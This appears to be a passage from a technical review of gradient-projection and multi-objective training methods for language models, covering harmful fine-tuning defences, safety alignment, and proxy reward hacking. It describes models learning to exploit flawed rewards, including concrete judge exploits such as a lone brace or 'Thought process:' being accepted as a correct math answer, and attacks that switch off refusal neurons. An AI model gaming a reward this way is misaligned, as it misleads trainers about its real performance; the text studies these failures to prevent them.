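In the main experiment, a four-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews from 1,000 training examples, some of which had been replaced with harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses to 1,000 harmful prompts. Accuracy is averaged over five proportions of harmful training examples, two of which the table omits.

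| Training | 5% harmful | 10% harmful | 25% harmful | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1 | 16.7 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

When only 5 per cent of the data was harmful, mixing did as well as SafeGrad. At higher percentages, SafeGrad did far better, and the same was true on average for a Llama model and a Qwen model.

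It is much less clear that projection explains the improvement. The mixed-in examples made up about a tenth of the training data, whereas SafeGrad applies an alignment gradient at full weight on every step and uses a different alignment loss. When Yi and colleagues kept the projection but replaced the KL loss with ordinary training on refusals, unsafe responses rose from 4.4 to 11.7 per cent with 20 per cent harmful data, compared with 32.7 per cent for mixing. With only ten trusted examples, the same replacement raised unsafe responses from 4.6 to 31.5 per cent.

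Their comparisons don't include a run with the KL loss at full weight and no projection. At a cosine of −0.05, such a run might do nearly as well as one with projection. Projection raises the weight on the alignment gradient from 1 to only 1.05 if the two gradients are equally long, but to 6 if the customer's gradient is 100 times as long, which could matter a good deal. A ratio like that is possible because the KL loss is at its minimum in the original model, where its gradient is zero. For the same reason, projection does nothing on the first step.

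SafeGrad used nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning, and about twice as much with the simpler alignment loss.

### Protecting general ability during safety training

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles by training on 10,000 safety examples while protecting general ability. Every few steps, its method, OGPSA, computes one reference gradient for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, each from up to 200 examples. It then removes from the safety gradient the component in the plane they span. The subspace projection of Deng and colleagues instead keeps only the component inside a trusted subspace.

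Sun and colleagues prove that the projected gradient improves safety faster than any other direction that leaves the reference losses unchanged to first order. This condition is strict enough that OGPSA removes even the parts of the safety gradient that would have improved general ability. OGPSA never trains on the reference data, so it is not a form of mixing.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on safety examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO). StrongReject and WildChat test safety, IFEval tests instruction following, and SimpleQA and MMLU test knowledge. Higher scores are better on all five.

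| Training | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| Safety data only | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| With 10,000 general examples mixed in | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
| OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |

Mixing weakened the safety training, but OGPSA kept nearly all of it and improved instruction following. On Llama, OGPSA raised the IFEval score from 43.3 to 57.7, still below the original 67.3, while the WildChat score fell from 59.4 to 45.8.

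The headline figure is less informative than these scores because it averages relative changes across ten benchmarks. This gives heavy weight to SimpleQA, where the original models answer only 2 to 3 per cent of questions correctly. Sun and colleagues report that the average gain over the original model rose from 34.0 to 42.7 per cent on Qwen and from 19.7 to 33.0 per cent on Llama. SimpleQA accounts for about 86 per cent of the improvement on Qwen. On Llama it accounts for more than the whole improvement, so training on safety data alone does slightly better on the other nine benchmarks combined.

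Comparing reference gradients gives better evidence that the direction of the projection matters. Under DPO alone, the SimpleQA score fell from 3.3 to 1.6. It was 1.9 with projection against the helpfulness gradient and 3.2 with projection against the truthfulness gradient. Each projection removes a single direction, so a general slowing of training would not explain the difference.

OGPSA also raised the StrongReject score under DPO, from 63.6 to 72.6, which the theory doesn't explain well. Removing part of the safety gradient cannot increase the immediate gain in safety along the raw gradient, so some of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps the optimizer's rescaling or reduced overfitting.

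Training took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes with safety data alone and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in.

### NeuronGuard: projecting one gradient at random

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, train a model on a user's task while also training it to refuse harmful requests, even when an attacker switches off the neurons most responsible for refusing. When the gradients for the two objectives conflict, they pick one at random and use projection to remove the part that points against the other. Applied to a proxy and its target, this would protect the proxy on half of the conflicting steps.

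They report conflict "in a large fraction" of steps when Llama learned the sentiment task, but give no percentage. Noise alone makes about half of all near-zero cosines negative, so this is weak evidence that the objectives really oppose each other.

Their comparison of projection rules, averaged over ten seeds, shows a very large effect.

| Treatment of the two gradients | Task accuracy | Success rate of the neuron attack |
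|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Both projected | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| One projected, chosen at random | 0.92 | 0.04 |

Conflict does not easily explain these numbers. On any conflicting step, the average of the two possible one-sided updates lies exactly halfway between the plain sum and the update with both gradients projected, yet the random rule beats both by a wide margin. Gao and colleagues suggest that projecting both gradients shrinks the update too much, but when conflict is mild, projecting both usually makes the update longer, as in the running example. An accuracy of 0.59 on a two-way classification task is also close to guessing, and the run without projection was poor at refusing as well, so it did not trade one objective for the other. Training may have failed in that run, and repeating it with a lower learning rate would be a simple check.

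### Limited alignment data and unwanted generalisation

The most direct comparison of projection with mixing is in *Selective Generalization*, where Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven ways of using an alignment dataset to stop a model from generalising in unwanted ways. The dataset was less than a quarter the size of the training data and did not cover all the situations where the unwanted behaviour appeared.

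In one experiment, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer that was always right and asked for confirmation. The model became better at arithmetic, but it also began to confirm wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine. For alignment data, the experimenters used examples of the assistant correcting a false claim about a capital city.

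Mixing these examples into training was not enough. Giving them more weight reduced sycophancy but also worsened performance at mathematics. Projecting the task gradient to be perpendicular to the alignment gradient gave the best combination of low sycophancy and mathematical performance, ahead of a KL penalty on the alignment data. Azarbal and colleagues advise caution because they used only six training seeds and the confidence intervals were wide. Projection also has no obvious setting to vary, so the comparison includes only one point for it but full curves for other methods.

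In the other experiment, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model was meant to learn bad medical advice without becoming misaligned on other subjects. The alignment data consisted of about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Plain mixing slightly lowered general alignment. A KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs, so projection did not lead as it had in the earlier experiment.

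The KL penalty has its own drawback. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that a model trained with such a penalty could not learn three of the four levels of a harmless operator-swapping task, while interleaving safety data did not affect learning. So how well interleaving compares with a penalty depends on how much the new task requires the model to change its behaviour.

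### When the reference gradient is wrong or noisy

In practice, a trainer projects against the reference gradient r. When r conflicts with the proxy gradient, projection changes the first-order effect on the intended objective by

|⟨g_P, r⟩| × ⟨g_I, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

This is positive whenever r is within 90 degrees of the intended gradient. A moderately wrong reference therefore does no first-order harm compared with the unprojected step, but it may not help enough. In the running example, the proxy gradient is 98 degrees from the intended gradient, just over a right angle. If the reference is (−1, 2.5), about 5 degrees off, projection leaves 59 per cent of the harm. If it is (−1, 3), about 8 degrees off, it is perpendicular to the proxy gradient and projection changes nothing. If the reference is more than 90 degrees from the intended gradient, projection makes the step worse.

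Narrow trusted data produces this kind of error. In the sycophancy experiment, corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic, but corrections about more distant subjects did not. The helpfulness gradient in Sun and colleagues' test likewise did little for factual knowledge.

In a model with many parameters, a very noisy reference gradient is nearly at right angles to the proxy gradient, so projecting against it removes almost nothing. Hsieh and colleagues show that when noise dominates, the average projected gradient is 1 − 1/p times the original, where p is the number of parameters. The method then becomes ordinary mixing. When the noise is less extreme, independent of the proxy gradient and spread over many directions, projection removes on average about 1/(1 + n) of the first-order harm, where n is the reference gradient's noise-to-signal ratio, so it removes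 about a tenth when n is 9.

Plain mixing avoids this weakness because it adds the reference gradient directly, so the noise cancels over many steps and the signal remains at full strength. Projection divides by the squared length of the reference gradient, which the noise inflates on every step.

To reduce this noise, Hsieh and colleagues project against a moving average of past reference gradients. If each new gradient has a weight of 0.1 and the true gradient barely changes, averaging cuts the noise power by a factor of 19. The ratio of 9 then falls to about 0.5, and projection removes roughly two thirds of the harm. In their experiments, many multi-task methods without a moving average performed much like plain mixing, which may also help explain why Kurin and colleagues found so little benefit from such methods.

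Averaging works only while old gradients remain relevant. Sun and colleagues varied how often OGPSA recomputed its reference gradients during DPO. The model scored 3.5 on SimpleQA when OGPSA recomputed them every two steps, 3.4 when it did so every five steps, and 2.9 every ten. When OGPSA computed them only once, the model scored 1.5, no better than one trained without projection.

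## Common improvement directions and Pareto-stationarity

Projection removes the harmful part of a single update, while another family of multi-task methods uses all the gradients to look for a direction that improves every objective. If no such direction exists, the model is at a Pareto-stationary point, and some of these methods stop there. This is a poor stopping rule when the objectives are a proxy and its target, because a model that has fully exploited its proxy can also be Pareto-stationary.

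### Pareto-optimal and Pareto-stationary points

A model is Pareto-optimal if no other parameter setting is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Nobody can check this for a large neural network, since it concerns all possible settings. Pareto-stationarity is a weaker condition that depends only on the gradients at one point. It holds when no direction has a positive inner product with every gradient. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Two non-zero gradients meet this condition only if they point in exactly opposite directions. If one gradient is zero, the condition holds because that gradient can be given all the weight.

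Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary, since a shared direction of improvement would lead to a better point nearby. The converse is false. If two objectives both equal θ³, both slopes are zero at θ = 0, but any positive θ is better for both. A language model that has collapsed onto one bad answer can also be almost stationary when switching answers would improve both objectives. Suppose it gives that answer 99.9 per cent of the time, its only other answer is better on both objectives, and its single parameter is the log-odds between the two. The slope of each objective is then about a thousandth of the difference between the two answers' scores on it.

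Pareto-stationarity and Pareto-optimality nearly coincide when every loss is convex. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that no other point can then improve on a Pareto-stationary one in all objectives at once. Language-model training has no such guarantee. Hu and Yu (2025), in *Leveraging Variable Sparsity to Refine Pareto Stationarity in Multi-Objective Optimization*, identify another weakness of Pareto-stationarity when objectives depend on different variables. For example, if one group of parameters affects only objective A and another only objective B, tuning the first group to A's peak makes the model Pareto-stationary however badly the second group is set. Hu and Yu propose a stricter condition between Pareto-stationarity and Pareto-optimality.

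### MGDA takes the shortest combination

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes its update from the convex hull of the gradients, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For two gradients drawn as arrows from one origin, the hull is the line segment between their tips. The update is the shortest arrow from the origin to the hull. If that arrow has zero length, the current parameters are Pareto-stationary. Otherwise, a step along it improves every objective to first order.

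In the running example, with weight w on the proxy gradient, the weighted average is

w (3, 1) + (1 − w) (−1, 2) = (4w − 1, 2 − w)

Its squared length, 17w² − 12w + 5, is smallest at w = 6/17. The update is therefore (7/17, 28/17), or about (0.41, 1.65), and its inner product with each gradient is 49/17, or about 2.9. The two inner products are equal because the shortest arrow is perpendicular to the segment. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, prove that the inner products are equal for any objectives whose weights lie strictly between 0 and 1.

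Equal gains depend on the units of the rewards. If the trainer divides the proxy reward by 100, the proxy gradient becomes (0.03, 0.01), and the gain in the intended objective drops from 2.9 to about 0.001. When two gradients conflict, neither gain can exceed the squared length of the shorter gradient. Li and colleagues warn that MGDA may therefore concentrate on objectives that have already converged and neglect those that have not.

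An experiment with auxiliary tasks illustrates the danger. It resembles proxy training because only the main task counts. In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on 500 labelled photographs, with two auxiliary losses on unlabelled ones. An existing method for weighting the losses reached 67.1 per cent accuracy, but adding MGDA reduced this to 49.3 per cent. With 2,000 labels, accuracy fell from 81.4 to 60.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to MGDA neglecting the main task.

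### CAGrad stays close to the average

Their own method, conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), limits how far the update can move from the average gradient g₀. At each step it solves

maximise the smallest ⟨g_i, d⟩ over all objectives i, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c ‖g₀‖

Setting c to 0 gives ordinary training on the average, and as c grows without limit, the direction approaches MGDA's. The table compares the methods on the running example. The last two columns give the first-order change in each objective per unit of distance moved.

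| Update | Direction | Proxy reward | Intended objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gradient | (3, 1) | +3.16 | −0.32 |
| Average of both gradients | (1, 1.5) | +2.50 | +1.11 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.60, 2.31) | +1.72 | +1.69 |
| MGDA | (0.41, 1.65) | +1.70 | +1.70 |
| Intended gradient | (−1, 2) | −0.45 | +2.24 |

MGDA maximizes the gain of whichever objective gains least. That may be fair when the objectives are two tasks, but with a proxy and its target, it gives up about a quarter of the available gain on the intended objective to raise a proxy score that has no value of its own.

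Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss when c is below 1. The update is zero only if the average gradient g₀ is zero, so CAGrad keeps updating the parameters when only the proxy gradient has vanished. But it converges to a point where the proxy and intended gradients cancel, a compromise that gives the two objectives equal weight.

They mention that g₀ could instead be the gradient of some other chosen objective, but did not test this. If g₀ were the gradient of the intended objective, g_I, every permitted step would raise that objective by at least (1 − c)‖g_I‖² per unit of learning rate. The proxy could then change the direction of the update but never turn it against the intended objective, provided the reference gradient was accurate.

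### RACO limits the correction

Chen and colleagues adapted CAGrad for language models in a method called RACO, which learns from preference pairs, as DPO does. The user gives each objective a weight, and g₀ is the weighted gradient instead of the average. CAGrad's correction can overshoot in this setting. It favours the objective that would otherwise gain least, which is often one the user considers unimportant. Noisy gradients in a very large model also make the correction less reliable.

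CAGrad builds its correction from a weighted average of the objectives' gradients. RACO caps each weight in that average at the user's weight for the objective, then scales the correction back to its full length. Chen and colleagues prove that, with two objectives and a small enough learning rate, RACO's guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss at each step is at least as large as CAGrad's.

The worked example has two directly opposed objectives, with user weights of 0.05 and 0.95. CAGrad put 69 per cent of its correction on the objective weighted 0.05, and the correction's cosine with g₀ was −0.46. The cap raised that cosine to 0.98.

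| Method | Start | After 1 step | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

RACO's correction points in almost the same direction as g₀, so its early lead over the plain sum comes largely from taking longer steps. After 100 steps the plain sum has the lowest weighted loss, so in this example the cap mainly fixes a problem that CAGrad introduces.

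The experiments with language models are more favourable. Chen and colleagues used the summary data described in the background section to compare RACO with a plain weighted sum and with AMoPO, which adjusts the weights during training. They measured how strongly each model favoured the better summary in 2,000 held-out pairs. RACO gave the best trade-offs between quality and brevity on both a Qwen model and a Llama model. On Llama, with a weight of 0.8 on quality, only RACO improved brevity as well as quality. Removing the cap did the most harm when the weights were very unequal.

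They also trained four models to be helpful and harmless, and asked GPT-5.1 to compare RACO's responses with those of each baseline, giving priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO's win rate ranged from 53 to 77 per cent across eight comparisons. With equal weights, it ranged from 47 to 71 per cent and was below 50 per cent in three of the eight. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, which would give each a standard error of about 5 points, so several results are too close to 50 per cent to show which method is better.

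RACO assumes that the user's weights express what the user wants, so a proxy reward should get a weight of zero. The cap then removes the proxy from both g₀ and the correction, and RACO becomes ordinary training on the trusted data.

### GAPO rescales the gradients

Li and colleagues designed GAPO to counter MGDA's bias toward short gradients. They divide each gradient by its length raised to a power p, which they set to 1 or 2, before finding the shortest combination. With p = 1, each objective improves in proportion to the length of its gradient.

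They trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with PPO, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Safe RLHF, one of the baselines, maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. The table gives average scores on one of their two sets of test prompts.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
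| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Training on helpfulness alone greatly reduced harmlessness, which MGDA and GAPO avoided. With p = 1, rescaling raised harmlessness by about 2 points without reducing helpfulness. However, the reward models that produced these scores also supplied the training rewards, so a policy that exploited flaws in both reward models would score just as well.

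Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge responses to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 designed to provoke harmful answers. GAPO with p = 1 did better than Safe RLHF, and much better than GAPO with p = 2. The two versions had received about equal average scores from the reward models, so GPT-4o's judgments showed a difference that the training rewards did not.

To save memory, GAPO uses only the last layer's gradients. This weakens the guarantee of a common improvement, because a combination that helps both objectives in the last layer can still harm one of them through the other layers.

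### An exploited proxy passes the test

When the proxy reward peaks during training, the proxy gradient is zero. The shortest vector in the convex hull is then also zero, whatever the intended gradient is. MGDA stops, and the model counts as Pareto-stationary even if a step along the intended gradient would greatly improve it on the intended objective.

*Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) gives a one-parameter example with losses ½θ² and ½(θ − 1)², where every θ from 0 to 1 is Pareto-stationary. Suppose the first is the intended loss and the second is the proxy loss. If training starts at θ = −0.5, MGDA with small steps stops at 0, the best point for the intended objective. If it starts at 1.5, MGDA stops at 1, the best point for the proxy, where the intended loss is ½. The test for Pareto-stationarity gives the same result at both points.

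A test for true Pareto-optimality would not solve the problem. The point θ = 1 is Pareto-optimal, because any move away from it makes the proxy loss worse. In the two-output model of a rare exploit, the proxy and intended gradients are exactly opposed at every exploit rate, so a model that exploits its reward 1 per cent of the time and one that does so 99 per cent of the time both pass the test. Pareto-stationarity means only that no small step improves both scores at first order, not that the model behaves as intended.

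*Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* proposes the stricter condition that every objective's gradient be zero. The exploited model at θ = 1 fails this condition because the intended gradient there is not zero. The intended gradient is enough to establish this, so comparing it with the proxy gradient adds nothing.

Rescaling does not fix the test either. Near the proxy's peak, the proxy gradient is tiny and mostly noise, and GAPO with p = 1 would scale it up until it counted as much as the intended gradient. At the peak, the rescaled gradient is undefined.

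Noise also causes the opposite error. Suppose the two true gradients are equally long and exactly opposed, and each measured gradient has a noise-to-signal ratio of 9 with independent errors. The true gradients cancel and leave the noise, so the shortest vector is about twice as long as either true gradient. MGDA would then take a step that seems to improve both objectives but is almost entirely noise.

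### Four methods with three rewards

Lu and Jiang compared several ways to combine rewards, including MGDA and three other methods from multi-task learning. GradNorm gives larger weighted gradients to objectives that have improved slowly. Nash-MTL chooses weights so that each objective's weight times its first-order gain equals 1, which gives more weight to objectives that gain little. FAMO adjusts the weights according to how quickly each loss has been falling.

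On IFEval, the three rewards were for instruction following, conciseness, and helpfulness. Helpfulness was measured by capped word count, a crude proxy for quality. The results are averages over three seeds.

| Method | Helpfulness (word count) | Following instructions | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| MGDA | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| GradNorm | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
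| Nash-MTL | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| FAMO | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

MGDA and FAMO maximised the word count and did much worse than equal weights at following instructions. Judging by the gain Lu and Jiang report for equal weights, the model started at about 0.50 on this measure, so MGDA barely improved it and FAMO did not improve it. Both methods still scored highly on conciseness, which is possible with long responses because that reward only compares a response with earlier ones. GradNorm and Nash-MTL came close to equal weights at following instructions, but their helpfulness scores varied widely between seeds.

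The zero-gradient problem may explain MGDA's result. Once every response reaches the 150-word cap, all rollouts earn the same helpfulness reward and the helpfulness gradient is zero. The shortest vector is then zero too, so MGDA cannot improve instruction following. Lu and Jiang do not report MGDA's weights over time, which would show whether this happened.

On MATH-500, MGDA had the largest fall in accuracy of any method on the small Qwen2.5 base model, losing 0.42 from its peak, compared with 0.14 for equal weights. In theory, MGDA should never lower an objective at first order, so the earlier explanations for the decline under equal weights probably apply here too. MGDA also ran without the KL penalty that most other methods used, which may account for part of the gap. The order reversed on the small Qwen3 model, where all four multi-task methods improved accuracy, clarity and conciseness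 together, while equal weights lost 0.20 in accuracy from the peak. Each of these MATH-500 results comes from a single run.

### A floor under the intended objective

A constraint treats the two objectives differently from the start. The trainer chooses a floor b and solves

maximise J_P(θ) subject to J_I(θ) ≥ b

The proxy reward may rise as long as the intended objective, J_I, stays above the floor. An exploited model with J_I below the floor fails this test even if its proxy gradient is zero, because the test depends on the value of J_I, not its gradient.

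A weaker rule requires only that each step not lower the intended objective. To first order, the permitted step closest to the proxy gradient is the one-sided projection from the previous section. The rule doesn't account for earlier losses, so if measurement errors let the model drift to an exploited peak, staying there satisfies the rule.

The usual way to enforce a floor is with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on the intended objective that changes during training:

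λ ← max(0, λ + η (b − J_I))

Here η sets how fast λ changes, and the update follows g_P + λg_I. λ grows while J_I is below the floor. At an exploited peak, g_P is zero, so the update is λg_I, which leads away from the peak.

Safe RLHF works in this way, and Li and colleagues criticize it for raising harmlessness only slightly, from 1.78 to 1.83. They suspect that the model nearly met the safety limit before training, so the weight on harmlessness soon dropped. Their criticism is fair if the goal is to improve both objectives, but the small gain is the desired result if the goal is to raise a proxy without harming the target.

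The choice of floor determines how much of its improvement a model can lose. In the one-parameter example, a model that starts at θ = −0.5 has an intended loss of 1/8. If the trainer only requires the loss to stay at or below this level, the model can improve until θ = 0 and then lose all of that improvement as it moves on to θ = 0.5. Setting the floor at the best value measured so far, less an allowance for measurement error, would stop the decline much earlier.

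A multiplier also enforces the floor only loosely. In Lu and Jiang's IFEval runs, the Lagrangian method had floors of 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.85 for conciseness. Helpfulness ended at 0.74, but conciseness ended at 0.58. Training with equal weights and no floors reached both levels. A trainer therefore has to measure the intended objective directly and restore an earlier checkpoint if it falls too far. Restoring a checkpoint also works when the model has collapsed onto a single exploit and the intended gradient is too small for λ to bring the model back quickly.

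## What a single step cannot show

Even if a trainer could measure the inner product between an update and the intended gradient exactly, the result would apply only to the next short step. Later steps can undo a gain or make up for a loss, so the result is not enough to tell how the run will end.

### Why a good direction can turn bad

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why training on a proxy can help at first and then do harm. They study decision problems with a finite number of states and actions. In such a problem, a policy's average return under a reward R is

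J_R(π) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a

Here η(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. Return is therefore linear in these frequencies. Each reward function is a fixed vector in the space of frequencies, so the angle between two rewards doesn't change during training. Karwowski and colleagues measure this angle after removing the parts of each reward that no policy can influence. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

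The directions available to the path do change. Frequencies cannot be negative and must fit the way actions lead from one state to another, so the achievable ones form a solid shape with flat faces. Inside the shape, the fastest way to raise the proxy reward is to follow the proxy's arrow, and if its angle to the true reward's arrow is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the part of the proxy's arrow that lies along that face, and the true reward can then start to fall.

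An invented example with three kinds of summary shows the proxy gradient turning away from the intended objective. The example has only one state, so the visit frequencies are the probabilities of the three summaries.

| Summary | Proxy reward | Reader's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Padded | 0 | 0 |
| Complete | 2 | 3 |
| Missing facts | 3 | 2 |

The angle between the two rewards is about 38 degrees (a cosine of 0.79). If the model starts with equal probabilities and follows the steepest path, training goes as follows.

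| Stage | Padded | Complete | Missing facts | Average proxy reward | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Padding gone | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Once the padded summaries are gone, the model can raise the proxy reward only by replacing complete summaries with ones that miss facts, which worsens the intended objective. At that point, the cosine between the two objectives' directions of improvement drops from +0.79 to −1, although the angle between the rewards is still 38 degrees.

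A language model never brings a probability to exactly zero, so it changes direction gradually. Under the idealised update assumed by the covariance law, the average rating peaks at about 2.19, when 3 per cent of the summaries are still padded, and then declines towards 2. The covariance at the start is positive and does not indicate the later decline.

The true reward can fall along a new face only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's arrow and the perpendicular to that face. In the example, these angles are 38 and 19 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the steepest path, so the angle between the arrow and the perpendicular never grows from one face to the next. The risk of a fall therefore grows as training continues, and is smaller for proxies at a small angle to the true reward.

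Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments on grid worlds, randomly generated problems and tree-shaped ones, and the true reward dropped from its peak in 19.3 per cent of them. The rewards were random and each proxy mixed the true reward with an unrelated one, so this figure does not estimate how often real proxies fail. They also solved each problem afresh at increasing levels of optimisation pressure instead of following one training run. The experiments show that the true reward commonly rises and then falls in small problems, but they do not test the path that gradient training takes through a large network.

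### Stopping at the turn

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping in time. The trainer needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved in visit frequencies) < sin(θ) × (length of the proxy's arrow)

This is the version in the paper's formal statement. The printed pseudocode reverses the inequality, apparently by mistake. Below the threshold, at least one reward within θ of the proxy would fall on the next step, and that might be the true reward.

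In the summary example, the proxy gains 2.16 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second. With θ at 38 degrees, the threshold is 1.34, so the rule, which uses no ratings, stops exactly at the turn, where the average rating is highest.

In the experiments, where both rewards were known, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also gave up a good deal of true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10 per cent in the randomly generated problems, where the median was only about 0.1 per cent, to about 44 per cent in a grid with a cliff that the agent could slip over. The rule loses this reward because it guards against the worst reward that the bound allows, even though most of the other rewards within the bound would have kept rising. If the readers in the example agreed completely with the proxy, the rule would still stop at an average of 2.6 and forgo the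 last 0.4.

A bound that is too small removes the protection. With θ set at 15 degrees, the threshold in the example is 0.56, so training continues to the end and the average rating falls to 2. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong bound can leave a trainer as badly off as one with no rule.

Nobody has a trustworthy bound of this kind for a language model. It would have to cover everything the model could write, including kinds of output that no one has examined. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgement, but an estimate from a sample of outputs is weak evidence about outputs unlike those in the sample. The cosine between two parameter gradients cannot replace the bound because it depends on what the model currently produces and can change at every step.

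### A correlation that holds for familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to current behaviour. It occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but training on the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy did. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits.

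If the base policy in the summary example is the starting model, r is 0.79. This equals the cosine between the rewards because the starting model produces all three summaries equally often. With other starting probabilities, the two numbers would generally differ. The example also counts as a failure under one account but not the other. The average rating falls from 2.40 to 2.00, which Karwowski and colleagues would count as a failure, but it ends above its starting value of 1.67, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it reward hacking. The fall from the peak matters for choosing among checkpoints, and the comparison with the base policy matters for deciding whether to train on the proxy at all.

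Laidlaw and colleagues prove how much of a proxy gain must carry over to the true reward:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies have moved from the base policy's. In the example, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.45 at the turn and at least 0.31 at the end. The actual gains are 0.73 and 0.33.

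The guarantee soon becomes useless for behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. If a model ends up always giving an output that started with probability p, χ² is 1/p − 1. That is 99 for an output that started at 1 per cent and about a million for one that started at one in a million. If the base policy never gives the output, χ² is infinite, and the correlation gives no information about whether the output is good. So a high initial correlation is compatible with any result once the model has moved far enough. KL divergence grows much more slowly, from 4.6 to 13.8 in the two finite cases, which is partly why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer a χ² penalty.

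They also argue that the penalty should apply to the situations a policy reaches, not only to its individual actions. In their insulin simulation, for example, the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. A controller that gives slightly less insulin at each decision stays close to the base policy action by action, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. True reward was −72,600 under the base policy and −599,000 after training with no penalty. With the best KL penalty on actions it was −73,400, no better than the base policy, while with a χ² penalty on visited states and actions it was −47,600.

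The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one reply, because the whole reply is a single action. In the language-model experiment, switching from KL to χ² raised the true reward only from 16.81 to 16.94. The difference should matter more for agents that take many actions, since small changes can then accumulate within a task as well as over training.

### Exploits that the model has not yet produced

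An estimated policy gradient has terms only for the rollouts in the batch, so an exploit that the model has not sampled has no term. The 1 per cent exploit from the earlier example appears in a group of eight rollouts only 7.7 per cent of the time. In a model with one adjustable number per output, if the exploit is missing from the group and the group's advantages add up to zero, the update leaves the exploit's number unchanged. A batch of 256 rollouts would contain the exploit 92 per cent of the time, but only 2.5 per cent of the time if the exploit's probability were one in 10,000.

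Shang and colleagues found that wrong scores on very improbable outputs have almost no effect even when gradients are exact, so unlimited sampling would not make a rare exploit easy to notice either. But the longer the training, the rarer those outputs must be at the start for this result to hold. In their bound, with feature vectors of length 1, each extra unit of training time divides the permitted starting probability by about 22,000. A reward flaw that is harmless over one training budget can therefore be decisive over a longer one.

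*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) investigates how many rewarded examples an exploit needs before it takes hold, using language models that judge mathematics answers. Some of these judges accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct solution. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained against a judge known to be exploitable, only 5 of its 76,800 responses matched any of 14 such patterns, and no exploit took hold. A reference gradient computed during that run would have contained almost no information about the judge's weaknesses.

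Lyu and colleagues then planted the patterns in the model by fine-tuning it on examples. For each pattern they calculated its exposure, the expected number of rewarded examples per step:

exposure = responses per step × probability of the pattern × share that the judge accepts

The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first pattern in only 6 of them. Each pattern that took hold had between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before it did.

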